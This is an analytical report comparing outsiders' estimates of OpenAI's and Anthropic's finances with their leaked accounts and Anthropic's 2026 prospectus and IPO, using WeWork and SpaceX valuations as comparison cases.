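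Outsiders could therefore use Microsoft's filing to estimate OpenAI's accounting loss reasonably well, but not its spending. Longport treated the $11.5 billion loss as evidence of how fast OpenAI was burning cash, but OpenAI's loss for all of 2025, excluding non-cash items, was only about $8 billion.

The leak also had limits. It came five and a half months after the year ended, by which time OpenAI had closed a $122 billion funding round. Journalists published only selected lines, so other readers cannot study the accounting policies or contract terms. Because nobody is obliged to leak the next accounts, outsiders cannot count on following the same measures from year to year.

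### How a light balance sheet can hide large obligations

Leaked statements for the first quarter of 2026 show that OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on March 31. Its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million, less than that of Salesforce, a software company. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from The Information, a technology news site that reviewed the statements. The Information also found about $665 billion of purchase commitments outside the balance sheet. Most are compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years.

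Under ordinary accounting, a balance sheet lists what a company owes for things it has already received, so it can leave out large spending commitments. If a company borrows $60 billion and builds data centres, its balance sheet shows $60 billion of buildings and machines and $60 billion of debt. If it instead signs a contract to pay a cloud provider $20 billion a year for five years from 2028, it has committed to pay $100 billion, but its 2026 balance sheet shows none of this because the provider has delivered nothing yet. The cost appears in the accounts year by year as the company uses the capacity.

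Leases are a partial exception. US rules put a lease on the balance sheet only once the tenant can use the asset, so a lease on an unfinished data centre is missing. A contract for computing capacity may not count as a lease if the supplier can choose which machines to use. The buildings, the chips and often the debt are on the suppliers' balance sheets. OpenAI depends on Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and joint ventures such as Stargate for this capacity.

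The commitments are 51 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue and about 13 times its total assets at the end of that year, which were just over $50 billion. The burden depends on when payments fall due and whether OpenAI can cancel, postpone or resell capacity it doesn't need. Spread evenly over ten years, $665 billion is $66.5 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run-rate of September 2026. Over five years it would be $133 billion a year. The notes to audited accounts normally describe large commitments, and a prospectus includes the most important contracts. Without these documents, outsiders have to guess at terms that OpenAI knows.

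Whether the commitments are a burden depends on OpenAI's future revenue, which even complete contracts would not show. If revenue grows to $300 billion, a bill of $66.5 billion a year is about a fifth of it, and having secured the capacity early may be an advantage over competitors. If revenue stays at $50 billion, OpenAI can't pay the bill without raising money every year.

### Why OpenAI has stayed private

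OpenAI said it announced its confidential draft in June because it expected the news to leak anyway. It had not chosen a listing date, saying there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". It did not say what those things were, but called the decision a complicated set of trade-offs and said the draft gave it the option to list sooner. Friar had reportedly said that OpenAI needed to stabilise its finances before an IPO, given its large computing obligations. Mawson takes this from the research firm Zacks, which cites Reuters. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out a listing in 2026.

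A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg in September that money from the new round could let OpenAI postpone its listing by one or two quarters. Another possible use was buying more companies. These reasons are all plausible. But a prospectus in the summer of 2026 would also have shown a slow first half, at a time when OpenAI's rival Anthropic was growing much faster. A company in that position gains by waiting for better quarters, whatever its other motives.

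Supporters of the private valuation can reply that, as in other private rounds, the investors who set the price see the company's financial records. The March round included Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. The dispute over revenue in October partly supports this reply, since the lower number came from documents that OpenAI's backers already had. That number, $50 billion, was also public by the time the November money arrived, so nobody invested at a $1.25 trillion valuation in the belief that net run-rate revenue was $70 billion.

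Reports conflict on what the backers believed before the correction. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, following the *Financial Times*, reports that investors had been led to expect $20 billion more in revenue. According to Mills's sources, investors had wanted the comparison with Anthropic. If so, they presumably understood the higher figure. The price under discussion fell from about $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion within three weeks of the report. But investors had proposed $1.2 trillion in September, before the higher revenue figure appeared in the press, so the correction may not have caused the cut.

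A more serious weakness in the reply is that some of these investors also do business with OpenAI. According to the leaked accounts, OpenAI incurred $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft in 2025, half of its total costs. Credits from Microsoft covered part of that bill, which is larger than the $11.6 billion Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by the end of September 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, paid it $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together 9% of its revenue. Coatue, which had a leading role in the November round, invests and does not sell computing, so the November price is somewhat better evidence of value than it would be if suppliers had led the round.

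OpenAI and its investors disagreed about the price even though the investors had access to the books. In September the investors proposed $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI wanted at least $1.5 trillion, a quarter more. Both numbers were opening positions, and the investors may not yet have seen everything that management had. But existing backers receive regular figures from the company, so much of the gap probably came from bargaining and different expectations of growth, which a public prospectus would not have changed.

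## Anthropic: what outsiders knew before the prospectus and what it added

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published a prospectus, on October 26, 2026, so what outsiders believed can be compared directly with what the accounts contained. Two documents from early June show those earlier beliefs. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), written for Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, arranged everything on the public record in the order a prospectus would use. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the research company PitchBook, listed what the prospectus would have to contain to justify the May valuation of $965 billion.

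Between June and October, Anthropic grew quickly and signed new contracts, and parts of its draft prospectus leaked. A gap between a June estimate and an October figure may therefore reflect new events as well as what outsiders did not know in June. The figures for the first half of 2026 are the cleanest test, because that half ended only three weeks after PitchBook's note.

### The public record in June

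Anthropic's announcements covered little more than valuations and run-rate revenue. In February it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation and reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion. By late May the valuation was $965 billion and run-rate revenue was $47 billion. Investors paid about $27 for each dollar of run-rate revenue in February and about $20.50 in May, so the shares became cheaper relative to run-rate revenue while the valuation rose to about two and a half times its February level.

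The rest came from leaks and from other companies' filings. Anthropic had shown investors first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion and projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, with an operating profit of $559 million. Smalera also found three large compute commitments. SpaceX's prospectus showed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, under a deal that runs until May 2029 and totals more than $40 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend over $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. Lenders were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. These total roughly $176 billion, though the sum mixes payments for services with the debt behind a lease.

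Outsiders kept adding to this list over the summer by reading suppliers' filings, just as they had used Microsoft's results to estimate OpenAI's losses. In July the newsletter capefearadvisors reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that a filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company, showed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site. This method misses any deal a supplier chooses not to file. For example, a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

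Rolfes identified five gaps in this record:

- Anthropic had published no gross margin.
- Nobody outside knew the mix of its revenue, including how much came from Google and Amazon, which are also its shareholders. Without the mix, outsiders could not tell how much existing customers were really increasing their spending.
- The projected profit left out the cost of paying staff in shares.
- Outsiders did not know whether the founders would control the company after the listing.
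- The total cost of computing from all suppliers was missing.

He stressed that the gaps compound. For example, the overall margin depends on the revenue mix, and he thought margins might be 15% to 25% on heavy business users and more than 60% on light subscribers.

### What PitchBook's scenarios could and could not settle

PitchBook used these unknowns to build three scenarios for Anthropic's value. Each starts from free cash flow (the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment) in 2030.

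| PitchBook scenario | Gross margin | Free cash flow as a share of revenue | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

The method is simple enough to reproduce. Investors require a return of 12% a year, and cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. If $F$ is the free cash flow of 2030, the value today is

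$$V = \frac{1.03\,F}{0.12-0.03}\times\frac{1}{1.12^4} \approx 7.3\,F.$$

The fraction gives the value in 2030 of all later cash flows, and the second term discounts it back four years. Multiplying the cash flows in PitchBook's scenarios by 7.3 gives its published ranges almost exactly.

PitchBook presented gross margin as the figure that would move the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars, but 2030 revenue also changes from one scenario to the next. At the middle of each range, moving from the bear margin to the bull margin with revenue fixed at $300 billion raises the value from $380 billion to $930 billion, a 2.4-fold difference. Moving from bear revenue to bull revenue with the margin fixed at the base level raises it from $410 billion to $1.06 trillion, a 2.6-fold difference. On a logarithmic scale, margin and revenue each contribute about half of the total difference.

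Even a prospectus that settled the margin would therefore have left about half the range. No prospectus could settle it, because the formula uses the 2030 margin and the accounts stop in 2026. The other half came from what Rolfes called "a revenue path no prospectus can confirm". He estimated that justifying $965 billion would take $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at least seven times what Anthropic was earning when he wrote.

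### What the accounts confirmed and corrected

The prospectus supplied most of the missing information. The prospectus figures below come mainly from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

| | Outsiders' figure, June 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $15.7 billion | $16.3 billion |
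| Adjusted operating profit, second quarter | $0.56 billion | about $2.2 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue, second quarter | $0.56 | $0.48 |
| Share of revenue from the five largest customers | no figure | about 25% |
| Share of revenue through cloud marketplaces | no figure | nearly half |
| Founders' share of votes | no figure | 50.1% |

Outsiders had a close estimate of revenue. The leaked first quarter and the projected second quarter add up to 4% less than the true figure. The run-rates that Anthropic had announced were also consistent with the accounts. PitchBook lists run-rates of $30 billion for April, $47 billion for late May and an expected $50 billion for the end of June. Dividing each by twelve and adding them gives $10.6 billion for the quarter, and Anthropic recognised $11.6 billion. The run-rates therefore slightly understated the quarter, although a run-rate can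 mislead when a company picks an unusually good month.

PitchBook was less successful at converting run-rate into recognised revenue for the whole year. It forecast $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026. The leaked first half plus two quarters at the June run-rate would come to about $41 billion, so the forecast left almost no room for growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The nine-month total was therefore $33.1 billion, and even a flat fourth quarter would bring the year to about $50 billion. In August, R&D World used the same leaked figures but assumed continued growth, and estimated about $60 billion. The two forecasts differ mainly over the second half of the year, which the prospectus did not cover either.

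#### Profit and gross margin

The estimate of profit was much less accurate. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the second quarter was 19%, against the 5% implied by the leaked projection, so its adjusted profit was about four times what outsiders thought. The adjusted figures exclude pay in shares and non-cash charitable donations. Including them changes the half-year result from a profit of $1.6 billion to an operating loss of $693 million. The difference averages about $1.2 billion a quarter. In June, PitchBook had guessed that pay in shares would cost between $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion a quarter.

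The second-quarter margin did not last. Rolfes had warned that timing might partly explain it, because SpaceX was charging a discounted price until July, and he treated the third quarter as the real test. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% that quarter, but its adjusted margin fell to 11%, so its adjusted profit shrank from about $2.2 billion to $1.8 billion. The end of the discount is a plausible cause. Mowshowitz also describes a difficult period in which customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's improved. The prospectus contained full accounts only to the end of June, so it lacked the quarter most relevant to this question when it came out.

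PitchBook estimated gross margin by subtracting compute cost from revenue, which gave 44% for the second quarter. The same calculation with the prospectus figures gives 52%, between PitchBook's base and bull cases. This method is approximate because accounting rules count the computing that serves customers as a cost of revenue, but normally count the computing that trains new models as research. It also ignores cloud partners' fees, which can be a cost of revenue. Even allowing for this, the margin improved a lot from the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned in revenue. A bear case that needed a margin below 35% looked much less likely after the filing.

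#### Customers, resellers and cash

The prospectus partly answered PitchBook's question about customers. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, a high concentration, though Anthropic could survive losing any one of them. PitchBook had been more worried about Amazon and Google, which it guessed might account for 15% to 30% of revenue. The top-five figure doesn't show whether that guess was right, because a business that buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace may be counted as a separate customer rather than as part of Amazon's share.

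Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic reports these sales gross, before the marketplace's cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* had warned in June that this practice inflates Anthropic's figures relative to those of companies that report net. Knowing the share sold through marketplaces, an outsider can estimate by how much. If marketplaces keep a fifth of what customers pay (an illustrative rate), Anthropic's revenue on a net basis is about 10% lower, or $14.7 billion for the half-year. PitchBook had suggested that the $47 billion run-rate might really be $25 billion to $35 billion, but that estimate also excluded everything sold to Amazon and Google.

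Counting revenue gross or net can change which lab looks bigger. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualises to $67 billion gross. The dispute in October showed that OpenAI's run-rate in the autumn was about $70 billion gross and close to $50 billion by its own net method. Anthropic was therefore slightly behind on gross revenue, but it would be ahead on net revenue unless marketplaces kept more than half of what customers paid.

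The prospectus's largest correction concerned cash. In June, PitchBook wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without producing any free cash flow, but Anthropic had kept nearly all of the money. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. PitchBook's formula values future cash flow but leaves out cash already held, so including that cash could raise its estimates by well over $100 billion, unless Anthropic has to spend it to reach the revenue projected for 2030.

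The prospectus disclosed some things that nobody had asked about, such as Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That share of first-half revenue would be around $1 billion, which Anthropic might choose to give up.

The voting structure was another open question in June. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects the majority of the board. Smalera had already reported the trust, but not the founders' special share. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. It is hard to say how much this lowers the value of a share, and the accounts don't help estimate it.

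### Why Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year was among the largest any company has recorded. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge rather than a cost of running the business. The charge was on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and it arose because the share price rose. OpenAI's fair-value charge in 2025 had the same cause.

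Anthropic's two funding rounds show how fast such a charge can grow. In May, new investors valued the company at $900 billion before their money came in. If investors had lent it $10 billion in February through notes convertible at the $380 billion valuation, and nothing else had changed the share count, each share would have been worth 2.4 times as much by May, and the notes about $24 billion. Anthropic would have booked a loss of nearly $14 billion because its shares had risen. It would have booked a gain if the valuation had fallen.

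The charge reflects a real cost, because the lenders end up with shares worth far more than they paid and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. A fully diluted valuation already counts those shares, so subtracting the loss from it would count the same cost twice. Mowshowitz adds that the notes had in effect already converted, so the charge should not recur.

Even an expert could misread the resulting accounts. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for publishing valuations of companies, analysed the filing two days after it appeared. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) gives an operating loss of over $8 billion after corrections for non-cash charges. That figure is the net loss excluding the charge on the notes. The operating loss was $693 million, and the remaining $7.6 billion came from items outside operations. The mistake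 probably changed his valuation very little, since the valuation depends on the margin he expects in 2036.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing

The June record was least complete on compute commitments. Press totals after the filing ranged from about $600 billion to $900 billion, largely because outlets counted different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $176 billion | The three contracts on the public record in June |
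| $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases detailed in the October prospectus |
| $441 billion | The 70% of those seven contracts, by value, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's total for all compute commitments, from the same filing |
| $900.9 billion | All compute and infrastructure commitments in the amended prospectus of November 10, including deals signed after September 30 |

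Phalippou (2026) gives the last figure in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* and notes that about $451.6 billion of it falls due by the end of 2030, with some payments running to 2045. The June total was too low by a factor of 3.6 to 5. Part of the gap arose because Anthropic kept signing contracts until November, but outsiders could not tell how much.

The headline totals can also overstate what Anthropic must pay. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with ninety days' notice, so a deal reported at more than $40 billion commits Anthropic to only about $3.75 billion at any moment. PitchBook estimated that leaving would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion in moving and duplicate capacity. Readers can learn this only from the contract terms, so the non-cancellable figure of $441 billion is more useful than any of the larger ones.

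Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The commitments due by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, well above the third quarter's annualised revenue of $67 billion. If the commitments covered all of Anthropic's computing, and computing stayed at 48% of revenue, revenue would have to average about $220 billion a year. This is close to what Anthropic was telling investors. A report carried by Euronext in August said its valuation rested on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, roughly the middle of the period. The commitments thus show how much growth management was counting on, but not whether it will happen.

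The exhibits to the filing showed that some of the financing also depends on growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The exhibits also describe $42 billion of notes that Anthropic uses to pay its chip rent to Broadcom, a chip designer. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, so $42 billion left for five years would grow to about $65 billion. If sales disappointed, Anthropic might get less money from Google while its debt to Broadcom grew.

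### From the filing to the first weeks of trading

Before the filing, press reports put the likely valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, and quotes for Anthropic's unlisted shares had implied $1.2 trillion in July. The day after the filing, Tully still expected $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. But Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the price range in the amended prospectus of November 10 valued Anthropic at no more than $1.4 trillion, fully diluted, and that the company sought to raise up to $90.4 billion. Singh points out that the same document could yield a valuation of $1 trillion or $1.3 trillion. Such a gap usually comes from using different share counts and different prices within the range.

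The drop from about $1.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion is a poor measure of the effect of disclosure, because the first figure was press speculation and the second came from an initial range, which banks often set low so that they can raise it. Mowshowitz offers a better, though limited, measure in the prediction markets, which marked Anthropic down by about 4% on the third-quarter figures. That is far less than the typical revision of 35% up or 26% down in the earlier example with two sources of error, in the case where outsiders' ignorance of present finances was fairly small. Leaks had already removed part of the surprise, and Anthropic's own investors had seen the figures.

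Demand was stronger than the range implied. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, which valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Singh's *Anthropic*. It sold 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million that the banks had an option to buy, according to its closing notice (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, those shares were worth $93.5 billion and made up about 6% of the company. The June share price had implied a value of about $998 billion on 16.94 billion fully diluted shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). That is $59 a share, so the price rose by about 41% in less than five months.

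Trading began on November 19 at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price fell to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The shares were therefore underpriced by 17%, and Anthropic would have raised $16 billion more by selling them at the closing price. The gain came while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

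The following week the shares fell as low as $73.85, below the offer price, during a wider retreat in technology stocks. On November 30 they rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news digest. By December 3 they had reached $121.04. That evening Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its Nasdaq-100 index on December 21. AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) notes that funds with more than $800 billion track the index. Those funds must buy the shares whatever they think of the company's prospects, so their buying may lift the price without adding information about the company's value.

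With about 18 billion shares, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the low and $2.2 trillion at the December 3 close. That 64% rise took less than two weeks, and news coverage linked it to swings in technology shares and arguments about growth, spending and proposals to slow AI development, rather than to any change in Anthropic's accounts. Some of the rise may be noise, because only a small part of the company's shares were available to trade, but it was larger than any revision that followed the prospectus.

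### How far valuations still differed

On October 16, ten days before the public filing, the investment research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic was worth $144 billion. It argued that to justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need twice the profits of the chipmaker Nvidia by 2035 (Dina, 2026, *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*). The prospectus weakened the $144 billion estimate but could not rule it out. Anthropic held $131.65 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so the estimate would value the rest of the business at about $12 billion. A value that low would make sense only if Anthropic wasted most of its cash on computing it couldn't sell.

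Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, using inputs reported in 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He assumed revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, a cost of capital of 9.74%, and three dollars of new revenue for each dollar invested. Revenue would have to grow by about 31% a year for ten years from the annualised third-quarter level. At that cost of capital, a dollar earned in 2036 is worth 39 cents today, so most of the value comes from profits many years away.

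Damodaran's own range for 2036 revenue runs from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. If value moved in proportion to revenue, the company would be worth between about $300 billion and $2.2 trillion. This is only a rough guide because slower growth needs less investment and a smaller company might have a lower margin. Still, that range of values is about as wide as the one in PitchBook's June table, although Damodaran had a 416-page prospectus and Rolfes had none. Damodaran compared reading the prospectus to studying a gifted kindergarten pupil's report card to decide how much to save for college.

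Other analysts disagreed about what future revenue would be worth. Chan Ahn, cited by the trading platform Webull, calculated before the filing that a $2 trillion valuation needs about $725 billion of revenue in 2036 if investors require a 10% annual return, and about $950 billion if they require 13%. In the first case, each dollar of 2036 revenue is worth $2.76 today, nearly twice the $1.48 in Damodaran's estimate. The two calculations assume different returns, margins and multiples of distant cash flow, and Anthropic's published accounts are little help in choosing between them.

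Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, argues that such models cannot work for this company. He gives his own valuation, "under $1 billion", without a model. In his view, even if the mathematics is flawless, the answer depends on inputs that nobody can know in an industry where the leader can change within months. He notes that in March 2026 the four leading AI developers were within 22 points of one another (1,481 to 1,503) on the Arena leaderboard, which is based on users' votes. He grants that a detailed model can be useful to a private buyer with a business plan, a fixed holding period and a target return. The buyer can use the model to set a maximum price and later check the results against the plan. A model that tries to find the true value of a public company from cash flows in 2045 can't be checked this way.

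Assuming perpetual growth of 3.5% instead of 3% explains little of the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion estimate, though he suggests the difference probably depends on that choice. The higher rate raises the value by about 6% in PitchBook's formula and by 8% to 9% with Damodaran's cost of capital. The large differences come from revenue ten years out, which is an even stronger reason for doubt because analysts must guess that revenue, whereas the growth rate is a technical setting.

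He also understates the revenue needed to justify the price. He calculates that $1.4 trillion at 25 times earnings requires $56 billion of annual profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. But investors who buy now and hold until 2036 need a return. At 10% a year, the company would have to be worth $3.6 trillion by then, which on his ratios means about $726 billion of revenue.

His valuation of less than $1 billion is no better founded than the trillions he criticises. If nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to Anthropic's future, that is a reason to give no estimate, whereas a figure near zero is a confident forecast that nearly all paths end badly. Holders of 18 billion shares must also decide whether to sell at a given price, and building a model at least requires them to state their assumptions. Damodaran states his, so anyone who thinks $1 trillion of revenue is too high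 can see how much a lower figure would reduce the valuation.

Events in the third quarter give Phalippou's main point some support. Damodaran attributes Anthropic's slower growth to OpenAI's gains, a shortage of computing capacity and customers moving to cheaper open models. All of this happened within three months, while the company's valuation depends on the next ten years. On the other hand, Damodaran published an estimate of $1.48 trillion before Anthropic set a price, and the offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That agreement is weak evidence that the estimate was right, because fund managers and banks use similar models and inputs, and because two weeks later the market valued the company at $2.2 trillion with the same published accounts.

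## WeWork and SpaceX: valuations before and after a prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus showed more profit than outsiders expected, so it isn't evidence of what a bad surprise does to a valuation. The usual example of a bad surprise is WeWork, which took long leases on office buildings and rented out desks and rooms for short periods. In January 2019 the Japanese investor SoftBank bought WeWork shares at a $47 billion valuation. Nine months later, after WeWork published a prospectus and abandoned its IPO, SoftBank rescued the company at a valuation of about $8 billion.

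### What WeWork's prospectus contained

WeWork published its prospectus on August 14, 2019. The company had lost $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion in 2018, and another $0.9 billion on $1.5 billion in the first half of 2019. It owed $47.2 billion in future rent under its leases, 26 times its 2018 revenue, while its customers had committed to pay it only about $4 billion. Its business depended on refilling its buildings for the length of the leases, typically 15 years. Anthropic's computing contracts create a similar mismatch.

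The pages on Adam Neumann, the co-founder and chief executive, drew at least as much attention. Neumann controlled the company through shares with 20 votes each. He part-owned buildings that WeWork rented, and he had borrowed money from the company. An entity he controlled had received $5.9 million of equity for the rights to the word "We". If he died or became incapacitated, his wife would help choose his successor.

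Over the next month, the valuation WeWork and its banks hoped for fell repeatedly. Press reports put it at about $20 billion in early September, then at $15 billion to $18 billion, and by September 13 at $10 billion to $12 billion. WeWork postponed the offering on September 16, Neumann resigned as chief executive on September 24, and the company withdrew the prospectus on September 30.

### Which of WeWork's facts were new

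WeWork had sold bonds in 2018 and had been giving results to bondholders and the press ever since, so some people knew the business was in trouble before the prospectus came out. That makes WeWork weaker evidence that missing disclosure can inflate a valuation.

| Subject | Public before August 14, 2019 | Added by the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Revenue and net loss for 2018 and for the first quarter of 2019 | Audited accounts and second-quarter figures |
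| Leases | The business model, and about $18 billion of rent obligations in 2018 | The new total of $47.2 billion and the $4 billion of customer commitments |
| Neumann as landlord | A *Wall Street Journal* report in January 2019 | A full list of his dealings with the company |
| Payment for the name "We" | Nothing | The $5.9 million deal |
| Control | Neumann's majority of the votes | The succession arrangement |

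The most useful new fact about the business was its total lease obligations. The facts about Neumann were more surprising but involved little money, since $5.9 million is about 0.01% of $47 billion. They could still matter a great deal, because an investor who learns that a chief executive charged the company for its own name will reasonably wonder what else he might do with several billion dollars of new money.

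WeWork's attempts to repair the damage help separate these effects. Neumann gave back the $5.9 million in early September. On September 13 the company halved the votes on his shares and dropped his wife's role in the succession, but the target valuation that day was the lowest yet. If the new facts about Neumann had been the main problem, these concessions should have helped at least a little. Investors therefore probably objected mostly to the losses and leases, and they could have known about much of this in the spring. It is also possible that Neumann was the main problem and the concessions failed because nobody trusted him by then. His resignation, which came after the offering was postponed, did not revive it either.

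SoftBank's price is even harder to blame on missing disclosure. SoftBank had been a large shareholder since 2017 and had seats on the board, so it knew about the losses and the leases when it agreed to the $47 billion valuation. Goldman Sachs, which was competing for a role in the IPO, reportedly told the company that it could be worth as much as $96 billion. Both had seen much more than the public had, and both had reasons to favour a high number. Once the prospectus was published, the valuation depended on fund managers who had no such reasons.

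Some of the fall had other causes. During 2019 investors had grown warier of companies with heavy losses, and by the end of September Uber was trading almost a third below its May offer price. The rescue valuation of $8 billion also reflects the failed IPO. Banks had agreed to lend WeWork $6 billion if the offering raised at least $3 billion, so withdrawing it cost the company at least $9 billion in expected funding and left it nearly out of cash. The fall to between $10 billion and $18 billion by mid-September is therefore a better measure of how investors reacted to the prospectus. Even that fall, of 62% to 79%, compares the price one investor paid with prices many others were willing to consider.

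### SpaceX valued twice by the same analyst

SpaceX allows a more controlled comparison, because the same analyst, Aswath Damodaran, valued it by the same method before and after it published its accounts. He later valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. SpaceX launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. It has also owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026. xAI had bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025.

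SpaceX filed its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026) with the SEC on March 30. On April 23, Damodaran's *To a Trillion(s) Dollars and beyond* (2026) used leaked figures to value the company at $1.22 trillion. SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20, and Damodaran updated his estimate in early June in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026). He used the approach he later applied to Anthropic, but with separate forecasts of 2036 revenue and operating margin for each SpaceX business.

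| Input | April | June | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch revenue, 2036 | $70 billion | $70 billion | |
| Launch operating margin | 40% | 45% | Gross margin of about 67% in the accounts |
| Starlink revenue, 2036 | $120 billion | $120 billion | |
| Starlink operating margin | 60% | 60% | |
| AI revenue, 2036 | $80 billion | $160 billion | Signs that xAI will compete for business customers |
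| AI operating margin | 50% | 25% | Falling gross margin in the accounts |
| Investment needed in the next five years | lower | higher | Heavy capital and research spending in the accounts |
| Initial cost of capital | 8.02% | 8.37% | Higher US Treasury rates |
| Value of the business, excluding cash and debt | $1.21 trillion | $1.22 trillion | |
| Value of the shares | $1.21 trillion | $1.30 trillion | About $75 billion of expected IPO cash |

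The value of the business rose by less than 1%. His April post gives the original valuation as $1.22 trillion and his June post gives it as $1.21 trillion, so the rise is no larger than the rounding in his figures. Nearly all of the increase in the value of the shares came from the money SpaceX was about to raise, which would have been added whatever the accounts contained.

This small change is the net result of larger ones. In April, Damodaran expected the AI business to earn a 50% margin on revenue of $80 billion in 2036, for a profit of $40 billion. In June he expected a 25% margin on $160 billion, which gives the same profit. His April forecasts add up to an operating profit of $155 billion in 2036, including $15 billion from businesses that SpaceX has yet to enter. Changing only the AI margin would have lowered that total by 13%. Changing only the AI revenue would have raised it by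 26%, although the company's value would have risen by less because a bigger business needs more investment. His slides, *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!* (2026), describe the good and bad news in the prospectus as offsetting each other.

The higher cost of capital offsets part of the prospectus's effect. If nearly all of SpaceX's value comes from cash flows after 2036 and these grow by 4% a year, the rise in Damodaran's discount rates cuts the value by about 9%, so the other changes must have added about 11% to leave it unchanged. If he raised long-run growth in line with Treasury rates, as analysts often do, the higher growth nearly cancels the higher discount rates, and the prospectus added only about 1%. Either way, its net effect is well below the 35% upward revision in the earlier example.

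Some of that effect came from information Damodaran already had. One of his two reasons for doubling AI revenue was SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, but his April post had already mentioned the deal and drawn the same conclusion about xAI's ambitions. He had also predicted in April that the prospectus was unlikely to change the value much, because any number in the accounts would be small compared with the growth he expected. An analyst who has published such a prediction may unintentionally favor revisions that support it. Damodaran's reasons for the revisions are defensible, but another analyst could have accepted the lower margin, kept AI revenue at $80 billion and arrived at a clearly lower value.

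Damodaran wrote that the prospectus had "made the story bigger, but also more volatile". His forecast for AI's share of SpaceX's revenue in 2036 rose from 25% to 40%, assuming the businesses the company has yet to enter stay at $50 billion, and AI is one of the parts he is least sure about. The simple example with two sources of error assumed that disclosure can only reduce uncertainty. SpaceX's disclosure reduced uncertainty about 2025, but it apparently increased Damodaran's uncertainty about 2036 by convincing him that the company would bet more on AI.

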